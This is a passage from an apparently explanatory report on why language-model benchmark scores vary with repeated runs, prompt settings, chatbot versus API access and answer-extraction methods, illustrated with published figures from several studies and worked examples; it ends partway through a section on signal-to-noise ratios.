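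Coin tosses are a favourable case for the method. Its advantage shrinks when only a few questions ever change, because nearly all the information comes from those questions. If m questions changed over three runs, the typical error in the standard deviation is at most about 1 ÷ (2√m), which is 6% for 60 changed questions and 16% for 10.

The published figures for *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* are detailed enough to try this. With four runs, a question contributes 0.25 to the variance if the model got it right once or three times, and 0.33 if it got it right twice. The 118 changed questions therefore imply a standard deviation between 2.7 and 3.1 points. The reported figure is 4.1, which exceeds even 3.5, the formula's maximum for 200 questions. Chance could explain the excess, because the 95% range for an estimate from four totals begins at 0.57 times the estimate, or 2.3 points. Something may also have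 affected many questions together in one of the runs, such as a problem with the software tools.

The method can't detect such a shared cause, because it assumes that the randomness is independent across questions. Wang notes that this holds for the random draws that produce replies but not for the random seed used in training, so the method would not suit the retrained Gemma models. It could also fail if a server fault spoiled part of a run. Mixtral 8x7B would have looked very stable by this method, because its answers to MMLU-Redux were almost perfectly consistent even though its score varied by 9 or 10 points.

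It therefore makes sense to calculate both figures. If the figure from the totals is far larger, the evaluator should look for a fault before blaming the test. With only three runs, "far larger" has to mean at least about twice as large, because chance alone produces a ratio above 1.7 about 5% of the time.

When the independence assumption holds, a few runs are enough. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and concluded that two or three runs can separate run-to-run noise from the differences between problems. Further runs added little precision to estimates of how the models would do on new problems, because most of the uncertainty in those estimates came from the choice of problems.

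### A stable test that looks unstable

Suppose an evaluator calls a test unstable if its standard deviation is at least 0.88 points, the lowest figure in the high-variance band of *Olmo 3*. A model takes a test of 1,000 questions three times and scores 71.2, 71.8 and 73.0. The average is 72.0, and the scores differ from it by −0.8, −0.2 and 1.0. The squares of these differences add up to 1.68. Half of that is 0.84, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.92, which is above 0.88, so the evaluator labels the test unstable.

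The result is different when calculated from the marks on individual questions. Over the three runs, 108 questions changed between right and wrong, so the standard deviation is √(108 ÷ 3) ÷ 1,000, or 0.60 points. The typical error of this estimate is at most 5%, so the estimate is well below the cutoff even allowing for that error. The model's third run scored rather high by chance.

Mistakes like this are common. A test with a true standard deviation of 0.6 will reach the cutoff in about 12% of three-run trials. If a comparison includes six such tests, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will look unstable. The opposite mistake is more likely for a single test. One with a true standard deviation of 1.5 will fall below the cutoff in about 29% of three-run trials. An evaluator who has kept only the total scores can reduce the 12% and 29% error rates to about 2% and 4% by running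 each test ten times.

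## How do few-shot examples and other prompt settings change the score?

Two evaluators may reasonably use different prompts for the same test, and a change of prompt can move a score by more than the run-to-run noise. The change affects the margin between two models only if it moves their scores by different amounts. For example, a prompt that raises one model's score by five points and leaves the other's unchanged shifts the margin by five points and may reverse their order.

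### One question in two formats

Some of the largest effects come from the basic form of the question. The question about Earth's core could appear with lettered options:

```
Question: What is Earth's core mostly made of?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

It could also appear in cloze format, which leaves the options out of the question:

```
Question: What is Earth's core mostly made of?
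Answer: iron
```

In cloze format, the harness puts the text of each option in turn after "Answer:" and picks the one with the highest probability, instead of comparing the probabilities of the letters. The prompt never lists the options together. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the evaluator usually has to correct for length, which can be done in several ways. On OpenBookQA, a science test with 500 questions, Gu and colleagues found that the average score of 15 base models ranged from 33.0% to 54.1% depending on the correction.

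They also ran the same models on ARC-Challenge in both formats. Five of the results show how much the format can change a comparison:

| Base model | Cloze | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 49.7% | 27.2% |
| StableLM2 1.6B | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.0% | 93.7% |

Falcon leads StableLM2 by 2.4 points in cloze format but trails it by 23.4 points with lettered options. Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by 0.9 points in one format and 12.0 points in the other.

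Falcon's score with lettered options is close to guessing, but it can answer many of the questions in cloze format, so it has not learned to answer with a letter. Gu and colleagues followed one of the Allen Institute's models through training and found that it learned to do this after about 400 billion tokens of text. Before that, its lettered score on MMLU stayed near chance while its cloze score rose. Chat models can nearly always handle lettered options, so this problem mainly affects base models.

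### Solved examples

Solved examples in a prompt are extra text before the real question, and they don't retrain the model. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its text. This helps it answer in the right form, but it can hurt when a pattern is accidental, for instance if four of the five example answers are A and the model starts to favour A.

Base models can score much higher when the prompt includes examples. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for four base models, all in cloze format and with the same length correction. The scores were 5 to 10 points higher on a leaderboard that used 25 examples than in a paper that used none, though the two sources may have differed in other ways. Earlier analyses found little meaningful gain beyond five examples, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first few.

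The OLMES standard gives every model the same five examples for each task. Its designers chose them by hand from the task's training questions, checked their quality, and balanced the answer letters. The standard also fixes details such as the words "Question:" and "Answer:" and the space before each letter, which ensures that a letter is the same token in the option list and in the answer. It requires running each task in both lettered and cloze format and reporting the higher score.

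To see how much these choices mattered, Gu and colleagues tested five base models on three tasks with three variants of the standard prompt. One variant made small changes to wording and layout, such as "Correct answer" instead of "Answer", another replaced three of the five examples, and the last did both. The average score across all four prompts was within 1.4 points of the standard prompt's score, and usually within 1 point. Including the standard prompt in that average makes the differences look smaller. The largest change from a single variant was 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 questions in OpenBookQA.

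Even these small changes could change the ranking of models that were nearly tied. On ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B led Llama 2 7B by 0.3 points with the standard prompt, but Llama 2 7B led by 1.2 points with the new wording.

The variants all followed the rules about quality and balance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with carelessly chosen examples. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in two chat models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model with eight sets of examples on three tests: HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text), WinoGrande (filling in a blank) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options). The best and worst of the eight scores were 7 to 12 points apart.

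These gaps probably overstate the effect of the examples. The tests had only 100 questions, or 500 for MMLU-Pro, so the best and worst of eight runs can differ noticeably by chance. Li and colleagues report that all six gaps were statistically significant, but for each gap they tested only the most extreme of the 28 possible pairs of runs. After a standard correction for selecting that pair, only two of the six gaps would clearly remain significant.

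### Do chat models need examples?

In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical questions with zero, one and three solved examples from the same area of medicine. The test has 6,605 ten-option questions about 1,407 patient cases, and a model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question about it correctly.

| Model | No examples | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
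| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 35.8% | 35.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 34.4% | 34.7% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 33.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.8% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| LingShu 32B (medical) | 20.1% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 17.2% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 15.6% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B (medical) | 9.2% | 8.0% | 5.7% |

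The six general models' scores changed by at most 0.8 points. The largest change, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is about the size of its normal variation between runs, as it scored between 33.2% and 33.9% in three identical runs. All three medical models scored lower, and HuatuoGPT-Vision lost more than a third of its score. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts exceeded the lengths these models were mostly trained on, but they didn't test this explanation.

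The order of the nine models never changed, but some margins shrank. LingShu's lead over Qwen2.5-VL fell from 2.9 points to 1.0, and GPT-5's lead over InternVL fell from 1.1 to 0.2.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer, so the trial is also some evidence that examples have little effect on reasoning models' scores, though it covers only one benchmark. Li and colleagues tested another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, but they compared sets of examples with each other, not with a prompt that had none.

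With chat models, evaluators also have to choose how to divide the examples into messages, which doesn't arise with base models. They can put all the examples in one message, followed by the real question, or present them as earlier turns of the conversation, with each example question as a user's message and its solution as the model's reply. The second format makes it look as if the model had already answered several questions in the required style. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open chat models, uses this format for some tasks, including one with eight worked arithmetic problems. Gu and colleagues left the question of how to divide a prompt into messages for future work.

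For MMLU, however, *Tulu 3* uses no examples. It prompts the model to summarise its reasoning before answering, which gave consistently higher scores than the usual five-example format across the models tested. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers a later model family, adopted the same prompt for its chat models. The next report in that series, *Olmo 3*, still gives its base models five examples on MMLU.

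A chat model can follow an instruction about the form of its answer, so it needs examples less. The standard examples may even lower its score, because each one ends with a bare letter and so demonstrates answering without reasoning. *Tulu 3* reported higher scores after removing the examples and inviting the model to reason, but because it made both changes at once, the result doesn't show that examples are harmful in themselves. Examples that include the reasoning might have done just as well.

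Prompts that ask for reasoning can also change a comparison between different kinds of models. Gu and colleagues found that on MMLU, these prompts raised the score of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but slightly lowered that of the base version.

### Wording and the order of the options

Early studies of MMLU and similar tests found that scores depend on details of the prompt. Alzahrani and colleagues showed in 2024 that reordering the answer options could change a model's accuracy. But Gu and colleagues note that the same study found that model rankings changed little when the instructions left out the subject of the questions.

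*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open chat models with ten prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Some prompts invited the model to reason, and the question came at the beginning, middle or end. Depending on the model, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro and by 1.5 to 10.6 points on AGIEval. Changing only the random seed made little difference for most models, so run-to-run noise can't explain most of the larger differences.

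Those ranges leave out one of the ten prompts, which lowered every model's score so much that Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded it to avoid exaggerating the effect. They call the drop curious. It may have occurred because the prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter. A model that follows this instruction can't work through the problem in its reply, and many MMLU-Pro questions require several steps.

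To test the effect of option order, they moved the correct answer to position A for every question, then to B, and so on. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 4 to 13.5 points. This is a severe test because a model that tends to choose A gains on every uncertain question when all the correct answers are A. In an ordinary test, the correct answers are spread over the letters, so much of this bias cancels out.

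In an example from Nalbandyan and colleagues, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model led the 70-billion one by 1 point in one comparison (70.5% to 69.5%) and by 12 in another (75% to 63%). But these comparisons appear to pair the larger model's lowest score with the smaller one's highest, and then the reverse. Elsewhere the paper gives the range on MMLU-Pro as 6.3 points for the smaller model and under 5 for the larger, which matches the gap between each model's two scores. If so, the two models may have seen the options in different orders. The example would then be a good warning against comparing scores from different sources, but it would exaggerate how much the margin changes when both models are tested on the same version.

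Newer models may be less sensitive to these settings. Epoch AI found that four popular harnesses use four different prompts for GPQA Diamond, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. One prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, and another includes only a request for the answer's letter. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

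Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test with a single harness. The result therefore gives no sign of a large prompt effect for this model, but this variation could easily hide a real effect of two or three points. A gap of that size between two models is equally hard to interpret if their scores come from different harnesses.

### The same model in a chatbot

Evaluators usually send questions through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. But most people use a chatbot's website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions and perhaps other processing. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, most of them shortened, and asked every question five times by each route.

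Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than on the websites. The average gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash with extended thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Two attempts at the same question were also slightly more likely to be both right or both wrong through the API (96.9% of the time) than on the websites (94.8%).

The order of the systems changed too. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Small changes are enough to reorder systems that are almost tied, so the low correlation on MMLU doesn't mean that the scores moved very far.

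Two of the reversals involve models from the same company:

| Test | Models | Through the API | On the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.4 Thinking and GPT 5.3 Instant | 92.8% and 91.5% | 90.8% and 93.9% |
| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.4% and 87.3% | 88.3% and 89.0% |

The BBQ sample had 200 questions, so the API lead of 1.3 points amounts to fewer than three questions. The WinoGrande result is more striking because Sonnet's 5.1-point API lead disappeared on the website. Haiku's lead there is too small to show that it is the better model, but someone choosing a chatbot by the API scores would have expected Sonnet to do clearly better.

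Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to reproduce the website results through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions made the answers less repeatable but barely changed the accuracy gap between the website and the API. Across the five systems they tested this way, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. The circulated instructions may have been incomplete or out of date. The companies also don't reveal exactly which model answers on the website, so part of the gap could come from the website using a different version of the model.

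### One setting for every model, or the best one for each?

Giving every model the same prompt and settings makes the comparison easy to repeat and prevents anyone from tuning the prompt in favour of one model. But the shared prompt may happen to suit one model better. When Li and colleagues changed the examples on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, different models' scores often did not rise and fall together. The scores of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 72B tended to move in opposite directions.

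Even a single harness may prompt different models differently. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's simple-evals gives most earlier GPT models a one-sentence instruction before the conversation, two Claude models a long one, and reasoning models none.

The alternative is to find the best setting for each model. This is useful for finding out what a model can do with a well-designed prompt, and it avoids lowering a model's score because a format is unfamiliar. OLMES does this in a limited way by taking the better of two formats. However, a model's best score doesn't show how much its performance depends on the prompt. In the *SCORE* experiments on AGIEval, Yi-1.5 34B trailed Llama 3 70B by 1.3 points on their highest scores (71.1% to 72.4%) but by 8.2 points on their lowest (60.6% to 68.8%).

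Choosing the highest score also makes noise look like improvement. Suppose ten prompts are all equally good for a model, and its score on GPQA Diamond has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten single runs will be on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.4 points, above the model's true average. With two prompts, the excess is 1.2 points. If two models' scores are equally noisy and the evaluator tries the same number of prompts on each, the excess roughly cancels when the models are compared. But if a developer tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a rival's, noise alone gives its model an average advantage of about 3.4 points. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing each model's prompt on one set of questions and measuring its score on another.

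Epoch AI describes a similar trade-off in tests of AI agents, where the software around the model affects scores even more than the prompt does. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, changing that software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI considers standard software usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do.

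Li and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to draw the settings at random for each question. One question might come with one set of examples and the labels A to D, and the next with other examples, labels and wording. The reasoning behind this is easiest to see by splitting the score into parts:

observed score = true score + average effect of the settings + average chance error

Here a model's true score is its average over all reasonable prompt settings. A single fixed setting tends to shift a model's results in the same direction on many questions, so adding questions doesn't remove this shift. When the settings vary from question to question, their effects partly cancel. On HellaSwag, using random settings reduced the correlation between a model's results on different questions from 0.46 to 0.12.

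In their experiments, this method needed about three runs to reduce the standard deviation of the average score to 2 points. It took between six and seven runs when only one kind of setting changed from run to run and every question in a run shared it. Varying more kinds of settings and drawing them separately for each question both reduced the number of runs needed.

Random prompt settings are most useful when a model's users will write many different prompts. A company that plans to use one fixed prompt would learn more by testing both models with that prompt than by averaging over others.

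## How does answer extraction change the score?

Two evaluators can report different scores from the same saved replies because they extract the model's answer in different ways. Of the four common methods, two compare probabilities and ignore the written reply, while the other two use the written reply.

### Four ways to find the answer

Letter scoring picks the option whose letter is most likely to come after "Answer:". *PalmX 2025* (2025), a contest on Arabic and Islamic culture, used this method so that the length of an option couldn't affect the result.

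Option-text scoring, used in the cloze format, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each option. Evaluators usually correct the result for option length, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does in a test of advanced mathematics.

Pattern matching searches a written reply for set phrases. According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard script for MMLU-Pro first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for "Answer:" and a letter. If both searches fail, it takes the last letter from A to J that stands alone anywhere in the reply. A and I are also English words, so a reply ending "I can't decide" would count as choosing option I.

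The fourth method uses a second language model, often called a judge, to read the reply. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, had GPT-5.4 write down the answer it found and then compare it with the key. A judge can identify a letter that came up only during the reasoning, which a simple pattern can't do.

### One reply, different marks

Take the question about Earth's core again, with the options basalt (A), iron (B), magma (C) and quartz (D). Suppose a chat model writes:

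> Many people think the answer is C, because volcanoes bring up molten rock. But the core is mostly metal, so I'd pick iron.

With some invented probabilities, the methods could give these results:

| Method | What the harness finds | Choice | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | B has a probability of 48%, C has 42% | B | 1 |
| Option-text scoring | "magma" 0.42 per token, "iron" 0.30 | C | 0 |
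| Pattern: "answer is" and a letter | "answer is C" | C | 0 |
| Pattern: "Answer:" and a letter | Nothing | None | Depends on the rule |
| Judge | "I'd pick iron" | B | 1 |

The first two rows would be the same whatever the model wrote. In the second row, the length correction determines which answer is selected. If "magma" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, their product is 0.18, which is less than the 0.30 for "iron". The correction takes the square root of 0.18, which raises the score for "magma" to 0.42, so "magma" is selected.

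Extraction can also make the score vary from run to run. If the model ends its next reply with "Answer: B", the second pattern will match the letter and the reply will score 1. The score changes even though the model chose iron both times.

### How well do the methods agree with human readers?

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested eight open chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. One of their four prompts simply asked for the correct answer, another asked for reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter, a third asked for that final line alone, and the fourth included five solved examples. The models ran at temperature 0 and could write up to 512 tokens.

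Four people then read 1,000 of the replies to MMLU-Redux questions, without seeing the answer key, and recorded which option each reply chose, if any. The researchers compared these readings with letter scoring, with a list of 18 patterns, and with xFinder, a pair of judges that other researchers had trained to extract answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

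| Prompt | Letter scoring | Patterns | Larger xFinder | Human readers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set format | 0.747 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.982 |
| Reasoning, then letter | – | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.970 |
| Letter only | 0.941 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Five examples | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

All the automatic methods did well when the model gave just a letter in a fixed format. Patterns and xFinder did worst when the model reasoned first, as most current chat models do. With the reasoning prompt, the patterns found no answer in 8.2% of all MMLU-Redux replies, compared with 0.6% with the letter-only prompt. Letter scoring can't be used with the reasoning prompt, and it did worst when the prompt set no format.

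These misses hid the benefit of reasoning. Pattern matching gave the eight models an average score of 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% without it, while xFinder gave them 60.3% and 58.0%.

The method could also reverse a ranking. On OpenBookQA with no set format, patterns put Llama 3.1 8B ahead of Qwen2.5 7B by 4.4 points (81.4% to 77.0%). xFinder put Qwen ahead by 3.8 points (85.2% to 81.4%), and letter scoring put it ahead by 4.4 (87.0% to 82.6%). Llama's score hardly depended on the method, but the patterns counted 41 fewer of Qwen's 500 answers as correct than xFinder did.

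xFinder made mistakes of its own, mostly by finding an answer where the human readers saw none. The readers had judged 58 of the 1,000 replies to have no valid answer, most often because the reply contradicted itself or ran out of tokens. One reply explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". When Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction, the larger xFinder rejected only 1.9% of them. An evaluator could reasonably hold a model to its last stated answer, though, so this is partly a disagreement about the rules.

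More seriously, xFinder sometimes answered the exam question itself. The researchers gave it texts that listed the options and said one was correct, without saying which. For ARC-Challenge, the larger xFinder picked an option 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those picks were right. An extractor that does this can give marks to a model that never answered. The researchers designed these texts to provoke the error, so it is probably much rarer with ordinary replies, but a reply that stops before its conclusion could cause a similar error.

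### Are larger models easier to mark?

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open chat models with up to 70 billion parameters on 15 tests, six of them multiple choice. The prompt asked each model to finish with "Final answer:" and a letter. The reference marks came from a large judge that had agreed with human readers on 97.5% of 3,212 replies.

On the multiple-choice tests, pattern matching agreed with the reference on 88.8% of replies. The errors fell very unevenly across models:

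| Model | Change in average score when marked by patterns | Part due to replies with no match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | −7.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | −19.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 |

Qwen3 32B dropped about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. The harness found a "Final answer:" line in nearly all of the model's replies, so a check for missing answers would not have caught the problem. The problem arose at the next step, where the harness required the text after "Final answer:" to match the key exactly. The model may have lost marks for writing something like "B) iron" where the key had "B".

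A more careful pattern would probably recover many of these marks, so the result reflects this set of patterns more than pattern matching in general. The result also limits the value of a popular compromise, which is to use a judge only when the patterns find nothing. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with a small judge they had trained, and agreement with the reference rose only from 88.8% to 90.5%. When the same judge marked every reply, agreement was 97.7%.

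Missing answers were more common on hard tests. The patterns found no answer in 51.1% of Olmo 3 32B's replies on GPQA, compared with 1.6% on MMLU. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may explain much of this. Extraction can therefore distort scores most on GPQA, which is already among the noisiest tests.

Some evaluators now use a judge for every reply. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a multilingual European model, used one after comparing judges and patterns with 1,200 human markings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared APIs with chatbot websites, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and patterns as a backup, and obtained a usable answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 replies. One of the researchers checked 1,280 replies and found 17 extraction errors. But apart from a sample from one test, the check covered only replies that had been marked wrong or unreadable, so it would have missed most cases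 where the judge gave credit for an answer the model hadn't stated.

### Do letter probabilities match what the model writes?

Letter scoring assumes that the most probable letter is the answer the model would give in writing. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six early chat models by comparing the most probable letter at the start of each reply with the option given in the full reply. The MMLU prompt asked for only a single letter.

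Llama 2 7B's written answers differed from the answers given by its letter probabilities on 51.4% of the questions. It scored 41.0% on the written answers and 34.9% on the letter probabilities. Chat models often open with a word such as "Sure", so the letter probabilities at that point may describe a reply the model was unlikely to write. Llama 2 7B also gave written refusals to all the questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, whereas letter scoring always produces a choice.

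Other models were more consistent. For Mixtral 8x7B, the two answers differed on 9.0% of questions, but the scores were only 0.4 points apart (66.3% and 65.9%). As with repeated runs, gains and losses largely cancel in the total, so two methods can give similar scores even when their answers differ on many questions.

Written answers also generally scored higher in *Look at the Text* (2024), but the size of the gap depends a lot on the set-up. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attached each candidate answer to the prompt and chose the most probable one. Their models averaged 39.9% on MMLU this way, and 59.4% when they had to write only a final answer. Neither method involved reasoning, so it can't explain the 20-point gap. Molfese and colleagues found a gap of only 1.4 points on MMLU-Redux between letter scoring and xFinder when the prompt set no format. They had placed "Answer:" at the start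 of the model's own turn, where a letter is a natural continuation, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

### What happens when there is no readable answer?

An evaluator needs a rule for scoring replies from which the harness can't extract an answer. Suppose a model takes a test of 200 four-option questions. The harness extracts answers from 180 of its replies, and 135 of those answers are correct. A second model, whose answers can all be extracted, scores 71.0%.

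| Rule for the 20 unreadable replies | Score | Margin over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mark them wrong | 67.5% | −3.5 |
| Guess an option at random | 70.0% on average | −1.0 |
| Ask again (if 10 of the new answers are right) | 72.5% | +1.5 |
| Leave the questions out | 75.0% | +4.0 |

Random guessing also adds noise. The number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of √(20 × ¼ × ¾), or 1.9 questions, which is about 1 point on this test. Marking the same saved replies twice could therefore give different scores. Fixing the random seed would make the guesses repeatable but no more accurate.

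Leaving out unreadable replies tends to raise a model's score, because they are more common on hard questions. Even a few omissions can matter. On BBQ, Wang, Baumann and colleagues left out 2.0% of GPT 5.3 Instant's replies from the website and 0.7% of those from the API. The website scored 2.4 points higher, but its lead would have been about 1.2 points if they had marked the omitted replies wrong.

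The best rule depends on why the answer is missing. As with Epoch AI's failed requests, it makes sense to ask again after a server fault, but to mark the reply wrong if the model refused or never reached a conclusion. If the reply contains an answer that the harness overlooked, the evaluator can improve the extraction and rescore the saved replies without rerunning the model.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) marks unreadable replies wrong on a set of Korean tests, arguing that following the required format partly depends on understanding instructions in Korean. But the researchers first improved the extraction, which brought the failure rate below 15% for every model, and then inspected 160 of the remaining failures and found no valid final answer in any of them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* has a separate rule for failures of the judge, such as an empty response. It excludes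 those questions because the tested model didn't cause the failure, though no such failures occurred.

### Scores of zero

Sometimes extraction fails completely. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) gave models 100 difficult multiple-choice questions on actuarial science and told them to reply with only a letter. The harness marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a letter, and five models scored zero. Random guessing among four options has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting all 100 questions wrong.

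Schmidt traced the zeros to the adapters, the code that connects the harness to each provider's service. In some cases the model's reasoning used up the token limit, and in others the reply arrived in a form the adapter wasn't written to handle. One of the five models was the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4, whose standard version worked normally. Schmidt left all five out of the results and listed them in an appendix with the reason.

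*Olmo 3* describes a similar collapse in a test of the middle stage of a model's training. The model began to output special tokens (markers that chat software uses to separate the turns of a conversation), and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems with written answers, fell from 49.43 to 0. Such a sudden drop was probably caused by the format of the replies rather than a loss of arithmetic ability.

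A score of zero prompts someone to investigate, but a partial extraction failure can go unnoticed. If extraction fails on a tenth of the replies from a model that would have scored 90%, the result is 81%, which is believable.

### How DROP left a leaderboard

Partial faults of this kind affected a whole ranking when Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public comparison of open models, added a test called DROP. In this test, the model reads a paragraph and writes a short answer instead of choosing from a list. The answer is often a number it must find by counting or sorting. The harness compares the words of the reply with those of the correct answer and calculates an F1 score, which falls if the reply leaves out correct words or adds others.

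Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. Hugging Face investigated and found two faults.

The first error was in how the harness handled spaces and line breaks. Before comparing answers, it converted numbers to a standard form, so 10 became 10.0. But if a model wrote "10" and then started a new line with "Passage", the harness treated the two as one unit and didn't convert the number. It later separated them and compared "10" with "10.0", which didn't match, so the model got no credit for a correct answer.

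The second fault was that the harness ended the model's output at the first full stop. This cut decimal answers short, so that 12.25 became 12, and none of the five models that Hugging Face examined closely got a decimal answer right. It also penalised good models for following the pattern of the solved examples in the prompt. Such a model would give its answer, leave a blank line and start inventing the next passage, adding many irrelevant words before it reached a full stop. A correct one-word answer followed by nine other words gets an F1 score of only 18 out of 100, because just a tenth of the words in the reply are right.

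Hugging Face tried cutting the saved replies at the first line break instead. The new scores closely followed the models' results on other tests, which suggests that the low scores had come mainly from the marking. But in 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the model's answer began correctly but broke off at the decimal point, so the missing digits couldn't be restored. Hugging Face estimated that correcting the scores properly would mean rerunning more than half of the questions. The update that introduced DROP and two other tests had already taken eight years of processor time, much of it for DROP.

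The harness also followed DROP's official marking code closely, so a correction would have required a new version of that code. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone produced one. Repeated runs would not have revealed either fault, because both affected the same kinds of replies every time.

### Is probability scoring a good way to reduce noise?

For questions that a model answers without reasoning, Miller recommends scoring by probability to remove the randomness of sampling an answer. Unlike ordinary letter scoring, his method uses the probability of the correct letter as the mark. If the model gives that letter a probability of 60%, it scores 0.6 every time, whereas a sampled answer would score 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. The expected score is the same with both methods.

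In his imaginary true/false test of 198 questions, this would immediately cut the standard error to 2.1 points, which sampling reaches only after very many runs. Ordinary letter scoring would leave it at 3.6 points because, like temperature 0, it picks the most probable letter and gives a mark of 0 or 1.

The main objection to letter probabilities is that neither version scores the reply a user would see. For a chat model that starts with "Sure", refuses some questions or works through a problem first, letter probabilities may precisely measure something other than its normal behaviour. Reasoning also removes most of their benefit. The harness could let the model reason and then read the letter probabilities at the end, but this would remove only the randomness in choosing the final letter. A different line of reasoning might still lead to a different letter, so the evaluator would still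 need several complete replies.

Limited access to token probabilities also restricts which scoring methods can be used. *MORABLES* (2025), a test about the morals of fables, notes that OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens. In practice, these included the option letters, so letter scoring was possible, but option-text scoring needs the probability of every token in every option.

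Probability scoring is most useful for base models and for checkpoints during training, where the developer wants to detect small changes and has full access to the model. For finished chat models, averaging scores over several written replies takes more compute but measures the kind of output people will use.

Evaluators should use the same method for every model in a comparison. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scored open models by the probabilities of the option texts and closed models by their written replies, because the closed models' probabilities were not available. Any margin between an open and a closed model on that test therefore includes the difference in scores between the two methods, which has ranged from about one point to more than 20 in other studies.

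## How do evaluators decide which benchmarks to drop?

Hugging Face removed DROP from its leaderboard because its scoring was faulty. Evaluators also drop tests that work as intended, usually because nearly every model scores close to the maximum or because the scores are too noisy to guide a decision. Many rules for judging noise come from people who train models. They often choose between two sets of training data by training a small model on each and comparing the models' scores, and a noisy test can easily rank the worse set higher.

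### The signal-to-noise ratio

Heineman and colleagues look for benchmarks that spread different models far apart compared with how much one model's score fluctuates during training. They define three quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, for a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing power

noise = standard deviation ÷ average score, for the last few checkpoints of a single model

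signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

Dividing by the averages lets evaluators compare percentages with other kinds of score. If the two averages are about equal, they cancel, and the ratio is the range between models divided by the standard deviation between checkpoints.

Here is the calculation for two invented benchmarks:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of five models | 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 | 54, 58, 60, 62, 66 |
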